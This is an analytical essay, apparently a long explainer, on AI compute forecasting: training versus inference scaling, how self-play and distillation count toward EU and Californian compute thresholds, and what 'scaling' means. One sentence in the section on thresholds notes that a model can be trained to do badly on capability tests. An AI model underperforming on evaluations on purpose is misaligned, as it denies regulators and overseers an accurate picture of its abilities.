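| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

(The two companies use different text, so their losses aren't comparable with each other.)

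The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed, so nearly all of that gain must have come from RL and longer answers. This supports Ord's assumption that o1 and o3 had similar base models. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The loss figures don't show how much of the 22-point gain came from RL and how much from longer answers, because neither affects pre-training loss.

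The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to reasoning and other training after pre-training. But OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the loss figures don't correct for that, they could understate the improvement in pre-training.

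Pre-training improved quickly again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ord suspects that the sudden change came from how OpenAI measured the loss. The decline in Anthropic's loss sped up less, from about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025 to about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, counting its latest unreleased model.

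Even the milder figure is evidence against the forecast by Ord, who treated pre-training as stalled and longer runs as the main remaining way to make progress. Running a model for longer can't lower its pre-training loss, so this part of the progress comes from something else.

### Better methods as a third source

Some of that progress came from better methods. *Algorithmic progress* means getting more out of the same amount of compute through better network designs, data or training procedures. It changes the weights without requiring a larger training run.

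According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest training runs probably passed that total in 2025. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes RL, and a commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models. OpenAI credits its own 2026 improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two.

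*My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside guess that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data contributing to the rest. These shares can't be converted directly into Ord's, because the invention of reasoning models was itself algorithmic progress. The 45 shared points in the invented example could therefore count as a better method in one account and as longer runs in the other.

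Methods and training compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a network design that saves only 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but is worth four times the compute at 10^25 FLOP. A company that adopts the design while enlarging its training runs gets a gain that neither change would have produced alone.

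Finding better methods also takes compute, both to test ideas and to run the AI agents that now do some of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have given to experiments. Either way, some operational compute now goes into improving the next model's training, and comparing answer lengths will not detect it.

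### The falling cost of a given score

If models had improved only by running for longer, the cost of an old score would not have fallen. The cost of an answer is:

number of tokens × compute per token × price of compute

Running the same model for longer increases the first number. The model can reach a higher score by using more tokens, but it still needs 10,000 tokens to reach a score that took 10,000 before.

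*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For each of five tests of mathematics, science and games, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. The estimates account for both the number of tokens each model used and the price per token. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less.

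Cheaper hardware explains only part of this. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the full study, reports that, according to Epoch AI, the price of computation fell 1.5-fold each year between 1940 and 2001. If that rate still held, the remaining fall of about ninefold a year would come from other causes, such as smaller models that perform as well, shorter answers, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

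Profit margins may matter most when models have only just reached a score. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. A premium could hardly explain the whole 725-fold fall, though, because o3's price would have had to be hundreds of times its running cost.

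Developers may also have trained newer models specifically to do well on these tests. The results would then exaggerate how much cheaper useful work has become, but the improvement would still come from training rather than from running models for longer.

The rate depends on the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates by others of a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold annual fall on another.

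Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, which is evidence that doesn't depend on what companies charge. Some may write long answers, but a model must be fairly small to fit on one card, so it uses little computation per token.

We can't tell how models reach the newest scores from the falling cost of matching old ones. A company might set a record with very long runs and then train a model that reaches the same score cheaply. Cheaper tokens also encourage longer runs, because if the price per token falls tenfold, a user can generate ten times as many for the same money.

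### A cleaner comparison

To measure each contribution, researchers would need to run successive models from one developer on the same new tasks, with the same tools and surrounding software. They would also need to test each model at several fixed budgets, from an immediate answer to the point where scores level off. The difference between two models' scores at the same budget would measure the gain from better weights, and the rise in one model's score as its budget grows would measure the gain from longer runs.

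The budgets would best be set in FLOP, because a larger model uses more computation per token. Companies often keep model sizes secret, so outsiders usually have to count tokens or dollars instead. Separating the effect of RL from other improvements would also require copies of one model saved at different stages of RL, as the OLMo-2 study used copies from different stages of pre-training.

Anthropic's capability index does not meet this standard. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in publicly available ones. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 could therefore come from longer runs as well as better weights.

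The closest 2026 comparison is the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens each on a simulated company network, The Last Ones. Mythos Preview got further before levelling off, which supports the objection that training raises the limit of what longer runs can achieve. But the study limited tokens rather than FLOP, so Mythos Preview may have had more operational compute if it uses more per token.

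In AISI's tests on the harder Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke in for less than half of what it cost the older GPT-6 Astra, and in less than half the time, so its improvement didn't come from running for longer.

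## Does computation that produces training data count as training?

Producing training data is part of making a network, so a full count of training compute includes it. But published totals often leave it out, and the EU's rules count only some kinds. AlphaGo Zero's training total, for example, is about 540 times smaller without the compute used for the games it played against itself.

### Self-play

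AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to choose each move in its practice games. A 200-move game therefore took about 160,000 forward passes and gave the network 200 positions to learn from. Learning from a position, including the backward pass, costs about as much as three forward passes. So one game takes:

- Playing: 200 × 800 = 160,000 forward passes
- Learning: 200 × 3 = the equivalent of 600 forward passes

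Leaving out the playing makes the total about 270 times smaller.

AlphaGo Zero searched twice as much for each move, so its gap is wider. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11. The study calls this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of 540. The table applies these figures to AlphaGo Zero's 29 million practice games, assuming that each game had 200 moves and that the network learned from each position once.

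| | FLOP per move | FLOP for all games |
|---|---|---|
| Playing | 5.4 × 10^13 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Learning | 10^11 | 5.8 × 10^20 |

(If the network learned from each position ten times, the factor would fall to 54.)

AlphaGo Zero's training compute was about half that of the language model Chinchilla if self-play is counted, and about a thousandth if it isn't.

The choice also changes how AlphaGo Zero compares with OpenAI Five, whose published total of 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP covers only the computation used to adjust the weights. By that measure, AlphaGo Zero used less than a hundredth as much. But if a chart compares OpenAI Five's published total with AlphaGo Zero's full total, which includes producing the training data, AlphaGo Zero looks almost five times as large.

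The choice of estimation method can determine whether this computation is counted, without anyone noticing. The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the compute for a forward pass by three, then by the number of examples the network learns from. It gives the smaller total for AlphaGo Zero if it is applied only to the positions the network learned from. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the larger total, as long as the estimate includes the chips that played the games.

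Long-run trends also depend on whether self-play is counted. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, learned from existing photographs, so its total includes no computation for producing data. Including self-play raises AlphaGo Zero's total by a factor of 540, which adds about nine doublings to a trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

The larger total shows how much compute a developer would need to make AlphaGo Zero from scratch, while the smaller one is better for comparing how much computation different networks use to learn from their data.

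### Reinforcement learning on language models

The same question applies to reinforcement learning for language models, because a model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Counting that computation usually changes the total much less than it does for AlphaGo Zero, which ran its network about 1,600 times for each position it learned from. A language model can learn from every token it writes. Writing a token takes 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, and learning from it takes 6N, so writing accounts for a quarter of the total if the developer uses every attempt.

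That share rises if the developer throws attempts away. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten. For each token of an answer's length:

- Writing: 100 × 2N = 200N
- Learning: 10 × 6N = 60N

Writing now accounts for 77% of the total.

The share of a model's total compute spent writing attempts depends on how much of its training was reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training, meaning everything after pre-training, took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1. Assuming all of that was reinforcement learning, writing the attempts took about 5% of R1's total compute if every attempt was used, or 15% if one in ten was.

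### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have generated. When a stronger model generates the text, this is called distillation. Distillation uses compute in three steps: training the stronger model (the teacher), running it to generate the text, and training the new model (the student) on that text.

In a hypothetical example, a teacher model with a trillion weights is trained on 20 trillion tokens. It then generates a trillion tokens, and a student model with 100 billion weights trains on them.

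| What the student's total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^23 |
| Also writing the text | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The last total is about 200 times the first. Including the teacher's training makes some sense, because the student couldn't have learned from the teacher without it. But if ten students learned from the same teacher, adding up their totals would count the teacher's training ten times. Under this rule, anyone who trains on web text would also have to trace which older chatbots wrote some of it.

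Leaving out the teacher's training is also a problem, because the student may come close to the teacher on many tasks, and its small training compute total would then be a poor guide to its abilities.

### Turning long runs into quick answers

The teacher can also be the same model with more time to think. Ord describes a loop that turns operational compute into training compute:

1. Run a model for much longer than usual, so that it gives better answers.
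2. Train a new model to give answers of that quality without the long run.
3. Run the new model for longer, and repeat.

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning to imitate the moves its search had chosen. DeepMind repeated this for about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each, by Ord's count.

Suppose a language model with 100 billion weights writes 30,000 tokens on each of 10 million problems. A successor of the same size then trains on only the 300-token final answers.

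- Long runs: 2 × 10^11 × 30,000 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP
- Training on the answers: 6 × 10^11 × 300 × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

The long runs account for 97% of the compute. If the successor can answer similar questions in 300 tokens, each answer saves 29,700 tokens, and after about 10 million answers the savings equal the total compute used to produce the successor.

A model does the same arithmetic in a long run for a user as in a long run that produces training data. The difference is how the output is used, and that can be unclear, since a company might answer a customer's question today and train on the answer next year.

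Ord isn't sure the loop will work well for language models. Progress may level off after a few rounds, or each round may need a larger model. As of October 2025, he had not seen a company use it successfully for language models. The loop is most promising in mathematics and programming, where software can check which answers are worth learning from.

### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues propose two questions for deciding whether to count a computation:

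1. Does it directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. Developers could skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

AlphaGo Zero's self-play counts under the second question, because the current network guided every game. Erben and colleagues add that the positions from those games would be much less useful for training a different network. This is doubtful, at least for the later games, because the original AlphaGo learned a great deal from games between human players, which its network had no part in producing.

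Their second case is about auxiliary models, which help train another model. The developers of Tülu 405B, an open language model, trained it to prefer the better of two answers. Several models wrote answers to a set of prompts, and another model graded them. The developers then calculated how likely Tülu was to give each answer, and used the results to adjust its weights.

Erben and colleagues would count the last two steps. They would leave out the writing and grading, because other developers could reuse the graded answers. The counted steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used in the model's original training, but raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that methods like this, which use little compute, can greatly improve particular abilities, and that a compute total does not measure those improvements.

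Reusability is a weak basis for deciding what to count. In the example with the 30,000-token runs, the final answers could train any number of other models, so a reusability test would probably exclude the long runs even though they used 97% of the compute.

### What the law counts

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

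The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't that capable, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a capable model below it.

The threshold applies to "cumulative" computation. An introductory passage of the Act says this includes synthetic data generation as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025) interprets this in its guidelines, where it treats synthetic data differently from the Joint Research Centre study.

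| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play and similar practice | Counted | Counted |
| Writing reusable synthetic data that isn't public | Not counted | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Writing public synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a finished teacher model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a model that scores answers | Counted only if the two models train each other | Not counted |
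| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |

(The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also leaves out abandoned versions of a model in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.)

Under the Commission's rules, the student in the earlier example has a total of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. If the teacher had written ten times as much text and the developer had discarded 90% of it, the total would be 2.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, although the student's own training would be the same. Publishing the text would reduce the total to 6 × 10^23. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text, but the exception could reward a developer for publishing its data.

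The rules also treat two versions of Ord's loop differently. Suppose each round takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the long runs. After three rounds of training the same weights, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If the developer starts each round with a new network, no model's total exceeds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the guidelines exclude the training of earlier models used as teachers.

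The Commission uses a narrower count for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can generate language, images or video normally qualifies as general-purpose. Only computation that contributes directly to weight updates counts towards this threshold. One model can therefore have two training totals under the same guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

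California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ord says the law combines this with a test of the company's revenue. The teacher in the example would exceed 10^26 FLOP, but the student would exceed it only if its total included the compute used to train the teacher.

### Can longer runs get around a threshold?

Compute thresholds depend on training compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Ord argues that inference scaling makes it a less reliable guide, because a model below the threshold might perform like one above it if it runs for long enough.

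He expects this to happen first on a few important tasks, where someone might pay for 100,000 times the usual operational compute. The cost of long runs would make such a model unattractive as a mass product, but would be much less of a deterrent to someone who needed only a few answers, for example about how to obtain a biological weapon.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument against published benchmark results. The paper came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 111,300 tokens for models trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

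Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much operational compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). But the token counts differ by a factor of only 14 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude), and a model with less training is usually smaller, so it uses less compute per token. By the square-root rule of thumb, operational compute would rise only about fivefold. Replacing training may therefore take less operational compute than the paper suggests, though the comparison is rough because it groups together models of different ages and designs.

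The better evidence for thresholds is that longer runs stop helping. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year period, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. For example, gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, outscored it on every benchmark. A model far below a threshold therefore probably can't match the best models just by running for longer. However, the token count at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so today's limits may not hold for future models.

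Ruiloba Portilla finds it harder to dismiss the loop in which developers retrain models on the output of long runs. Models have become smaller relative to their training compute, and the cost of running one set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. Both changes make it cheaper to produce large amounts of good training data. But developers also want small, cheap models to serve their users, so neither trend shows that they are using the loop.

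Counting the long runs would include more of the loop's compute in the total, but this would solve only part of the problem. If those runs need less and less computation, a model could still improve a lot without reaching the threshold.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Even so, neither Ord nor Ruiloba Portilla wants to abandon thresholds. Erben and colleagues explain that regulators find them useful because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure against records of chip use without seeing the developer's methods. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer can train a model to do badly on the tests.

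The threshold can therefore pick out models for closer examination, and their capabilities can then be tested. Wrongly including a model is an easy mistake to correct, because its developer has a strong reason to object. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission has to find out about it some other way before it can act.

Erben and colleagues treat operational compute as outside these thresholds because the companies and users who build on a model decide how long to run it. This argument is less convincing for reasoning models, because their developers train them to make good use of long runs.

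Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models also trained to reason at length. He admits this would make the rules more complicated. Another option is to rely more on tests of ability that give the model plenty of operational compute. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take operational compute into account.

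Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still hadn't committed to a change, although dozens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) describes the pressure for an update. In July the EU amended the AI Act and delayed some of its rules, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that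 the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned. The Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The official text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Anthropic's recent figures are a reason for caution about raising the threshold. If it had been 10^26, the Commission would have had to single out most of the 2026 Claude models individually, including some that advanced the frontier, unless compute missing from Anthropic's figure, such as that used to write synthetic data, took them over 10^26.

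## Should "scaling" mean training compute only?

"Scaling" should mean training compute only when a prediction is about what larger training runs will achieve, because giving an existing system more time to think doesn't test that prediction. Training and operational compute both matter in a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and forecasters need to say which kind they mean.

In the narrow sense, scaling means only training with more compute, while the broad sense also includes using more compute at inference. An AlphaGo that thinks for longer has scaled only in the broad sense. Removing OpenAI Five's action limits wouldn't really scale it in either sense, since this would mainly give it more chances to act.

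It is unclear who first used these two examples to explain the narrow sense. They don't appear in Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0*, a glossary that Lagerros and Goldhaber created with users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The glossary has separate entries for training compute and operational compute, but none for scaling. It also measures operational compute in petaflop/s, a rate, so by that definition an AlphaGo that thinks for longer on the same chips uses no more operational compute.

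### What the scaling hypothesis predicts

The *scaling hypothesis* is the claim that training today's kinds of neural network with more compute and data is enough to produce abilities they now lack, perhaps even the full range of human thought. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), this idea was unfashionable before the 2020s. Much of its support came from the 2020 work of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows:

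loss = k × (training compute)^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Developers still increased compute. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much as GPT-2, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each was noticeably better than the one before.

A training-compute trend relates the scores of several systems to the compute used to train them. Suppose three models trained with 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP score 10%, 20% and 30% on a test, so a forecaster expects 40% at 10^28. The largest model then gets 1,000 times its usual thinking time and scores 50%. If the forecaster replaces the 30% with this score, the last hundredfold increase in training compute seems to have added 30 points instead of 10, and the forecast for 10^28 jumps to 80%, although nobody has trained a new model. To use the longer runs properly, the forecaster would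 have to give all three models the same extra time and draw a second trend.

Results from one fixed system don't test the scaling hypothesis, though they can still be relevant to it. If a model solves a problem after thinking for a long time, its weights were good enough to reach a solution, which makes it more likely that a better-trained model would reach one sooner.

Larger training runs don't isolate training compute perfectly either, because they usually produce larger networks, which also use more operational compute for every token.

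### Unlimited search

Silver and colleagues noted in the AlphaGo paper that tree search converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows. If unlimited thinking time counted as scaling, the prediction that scaling will produce perfect Go play would be true even if no one trained a network.

Language models have the same problem. Given unlimited compute, an untrained network that picks tokens almost at random would eventually write a correct proof of any provable theorem, and proof-checking software could recognise it. This would never happen in practice, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1000 possible texts of 200 tokens.

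But this objection applies only to unlimited compute, and a thousandfold increase is far from unlimited. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so an exhaustive search with 1,000 times the compute would look only about 1.25 moves further ahead. AlphaGo gained more than that from extra compute because its networks picked out the moves worth examining. KataGo uses similar methods, yet it lost most of its games to the ring attack even at 10 million visits. A system's gain from a realistic amount of extra search depends heavily on its training, so a prediction about that gain isn't trivial.

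Unlimited training would make the scaling hypothesis trivial too. Brundage points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a neural network can in principle represent any computable function. A large enough network could store the best move for every Go position. Predictions about either kind of compute therefore need a budget.

### Paying once or paying every time

Another argument for the narrow sense is that developers pay for training once, while someone has to pay for long thinking on every use. But the extra cost of long thinking falls over time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, in five years a run that takes 1,000 times the usual compute would cost about as much as an ordinary run does today. A workload that now costs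 $1 billion would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

However, much of this fall in cost probably depends on new training. Genewein and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 a year to better hardware and about 3 to more efficient algorithms. Some of the algorithmic gains come from better software for running the same weights, but others come from new models that do the same work with less computation. With hardware gains alone, a thousandfold fall in cost would take 17 years instead of five.

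### The case for the broad sense

Thinking time can replace training within limits, so both deserve attention. That isn't a reason to treat them as the same thing, because working out how much of one replaces a given amount of the other requires measuring them separately.

Researchers now also use "scaling" more broadly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses it for training compute, and estimates, for example, that by 2030 there will be enough data for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. But GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes a shift to inference scaling. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord treats pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference as three forms of compute scaling. He suggests that companies should divide their compute among them, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2, according to how much each improves capabilities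 per doubling.

The broad use of "scaling" is older than reasoning models. In 2016, Brundage wrote about scaling up AlphaGo's hardware and giving it more time to think as if they were the same thing.

Still, current usage doesn't settle what "scaling" meant in an older forecast. Someone who wrote in 2020 that scaling would produce some ability most likely meant training, since that year's scaling laws were about training. Many writers who now mean operational compute say "inference scaling", which distinguishes it from training compute.

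"Scaling" can also be defined too broadly to be useful. Genewein and colleagues multiply the annual growth from better hardware (1.5), larger investment (2.5) and more efficient algorithms (3) to estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. If any growth in effective compute counts as scaling, then so does a new training method, and it becomes hard to name any progress that isn't scaling.

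A better reason to count operational compute is that AI's effects depend on what systems can do. It makes little difference to the owner of a hacked network whether the attacker's model found a way in at once or needed 70 million tokens.

The way a system gets an ability can change the effects of that ability. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* gives an example from security. One proposed defence against model theft is to limit how much data can leave the data centre that stores the model's weights. If a smaller model can match a larger one by thinking for longer, its weights take up less space, so the limit has to be lower and is harder to enforce. However, the thief would have to pay for the longer thinking, which could restrict how widely the stolen model was used.

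### A pass at 1,000 times the compute

Suppose a model fails a task when it can use 10,000 tokens, then passes with 10 million. It has 100 billion weights and took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as in the earlier chatbot example. By the 2N rule, the successful run took 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 1,000 times the usual operational compute but only 1/600,000 of the training compute. Whether scaling succeeded depends on what the forecaster had predicted:

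| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Training a larger model of this kind will be enough to pass | Not tested |
| More compute of either kind will be enough to pass | True |
| No amount of thinking time will let this model pass | False |
| A model will pass at the usual cost | Not yet true |

Two forecasters could both predict that "scaling will solve this task", agree on every fact about the run, and still disagree about whether the prediction was right.

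To test the narrow prediction, a developer would need to train a successor with more compute and run it with 10,000 tokens. If the average trade-off found in Hex applied, 1,000 times the operational compute would have the same effect as about 300 times the training compute. That is only a rough guide to how much larger the training run might need to be, because Villalobos and Atkinson found that tree search could efficiently replace training only over a much smaller range.

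How the model used the extra tokens also matters. If it made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. The model could already do the task before the budget went up, but only about once in 200 attempts. If the task was to open a lock with 1,000 combinations, even a program with no training could pass by trying them all.

Giving an older model the same 10 million tokens would help separate these cases. If the older model also passes, the task may mostly require persistence. If it levels off without passing, the newer model's weights enabled it to benefit from the long run. That would support the narrow prediction, provided the two models differed mainly in training compute.

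### Jumps in spending

The same distinction applies to claims that AI has made a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls an advance a discontinuity if it goes well beyond the past trend, and measures its size in years:

size of jump = improvement ÷ past improvement per year

In 2007, computer chess ratings jumped by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than about ten years' worth are rare in any technology, and had verified only around five such jumps.

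Measuring a jump in years of progress doesn't separate better methods from more spending. Suppose Go programs have improved by 100 Elo points a year and a new one is 600 points stronger than the last, which equals six years of progress. If it runs on 64 times as much hardware, and each doubling of hardware adds 60 points, the six doublings account for 360 points. The remaining 240 points, or 2.4 years of progress, are the jump at constant spending.

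A forecaster should treat increased spending and better methods differently. Spending can keep growing only while there is more money to spend, and outsiders may be able to predict the growth from budgets and chip orders. A better method may arrive with less warning, and other developers can then use it without spending more. Forethought similarly distinguishes progress over time, which has been steady and impressive, from progress per unit of resources, which has been much less impressive.

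Operational compute can be increased faster than training compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes about five years. Someone with a trained model can use 1,000 times the usual compute on a single task immediately. We should therefore expect some records that seem sudden to come from long runs with existing models.

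The developer needn't be surprised by such a record. Before a run with 10,000 times the usual compute, it can try one with 100 times, which adds only 1% to the compute used and gives some idea of what to expect. Outsiders who see only the final result may still take it for a breakthrough.

Long thinking could also make the arrival of AGI less abrupt. Training a system usually takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI might be able to run a vast number of copies at once. AI Impacts doesn't think this would cause a discontinuity by itself, because the copies would probably replace software that was only slightly worse. The effect would be smaller still if the first AGI needed 1,000 times the expected operational compute, since chips that could have run a million copies would run only a thousand.

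### How sudden was AlphaGo?

Brundage published his assessment in March 2016, the day before AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. He thought AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui was impressive but less sudden than it looked, given the hardware, data and effort behind it. The largest version used far more computing power than had been reported for any earlier Go program. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program.

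Other programs were also improving quickly with neural networks. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years. Brundage considered this prediction only a year off.

Brundage noted that AlphaGo running on a single GPU was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. But that version was probably limited by a bottleneck. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was about 800 Elo points above the commercial program Crazy Stone, and going from two GPUs to 280 added only 430 more. So about two thirds of the 280-GPU version's lead over Crazy Stone didn't depend on the huge cluster.

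The 800-point jump still took more compute. Crazy Stone used no GPUs, while DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 of them for weeks. The comparison also exaggerates the jump, because some of AlphaGo's newer rivals were stronger than Crazy Stone.

Brundage also extended the trend from DeepMind's hardware test, which gave AlphaGo two seconds per move, to the equivalent of five minutes. He found that extra hardware or thinking time alone might be enough to reach Lee's level, a rating of around 3,500. Five minutes is 150 times as long, or about 7.2 doublings. To reach 3,500 from the 280-GPU version's rating of 3,168, AlphaGo would have to gain 46 points per doubling. The last step in the hardware test added 42 points per doubling, so the projection was plausible only if the gains stopped shrinking, and Brundage acknowledged that they might not.

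AlphaGo won four of the five games against Lee. That doesn't show that extra thinking time would have been enough, because DeepMind was also improving the program's methods before the match.

Brundage also saw the hardware test as a sign that deep reinforcement learning scales to larger hardware and more data. The test couldn't show scaling in the narrow sense, because the networks stayed the same. Jones's Hex experiment tested the narrow claim much more directly by varying the training compute.

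Some people have also called AlphaZero a discontinuity because one system could learn several games. AI Impacts did not investigate this claim, but questioned whether anyone had previously put much effort into building such a system. If nobody had, the jump might be partly due to the first serious effort on the problem.

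## What must a forecast say about how the system is run?

Forecasters need to state how much a system may spend on each task, how many attempts it gets, how long it may take and which tools it can use. If a forecast leaves these conditions open, the same model can pass or fail depending on how it is run. Most definitions of AI milestones specify only one or two of these conditions.

### Forecasts based on the brain

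Early forecasts were about operational compute. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much computation a machine-vision program needs to do the job of the retina, scaled it up to the whole brain, and got about 10^13 operations a second. In 1988 he predicted that a supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations a second by 2002, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed it in 2017. Neither could do a person's work, because fast hardware is of little use without trained weights. The 100-billion-weight chatbot in the earlier example needs only 10^13 FLOP a second to write 50 tokens a second, but training it at that speed would take about 3,800 years.

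In a draft report in 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra turned the brain's speed into an estimate of training compute. Her simplest version, the lifetime anchor, treats a human childhood as a training run. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. Matching the brain takes about 10^15 FLOP per second, a later estimate than Moravec's.
2. Growing up takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds.
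3. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP.
4. Cotra then multiplied by about 1,000, because she expected artificial systems to learn less efficiently than brains. That gives 10^27 FLOP.

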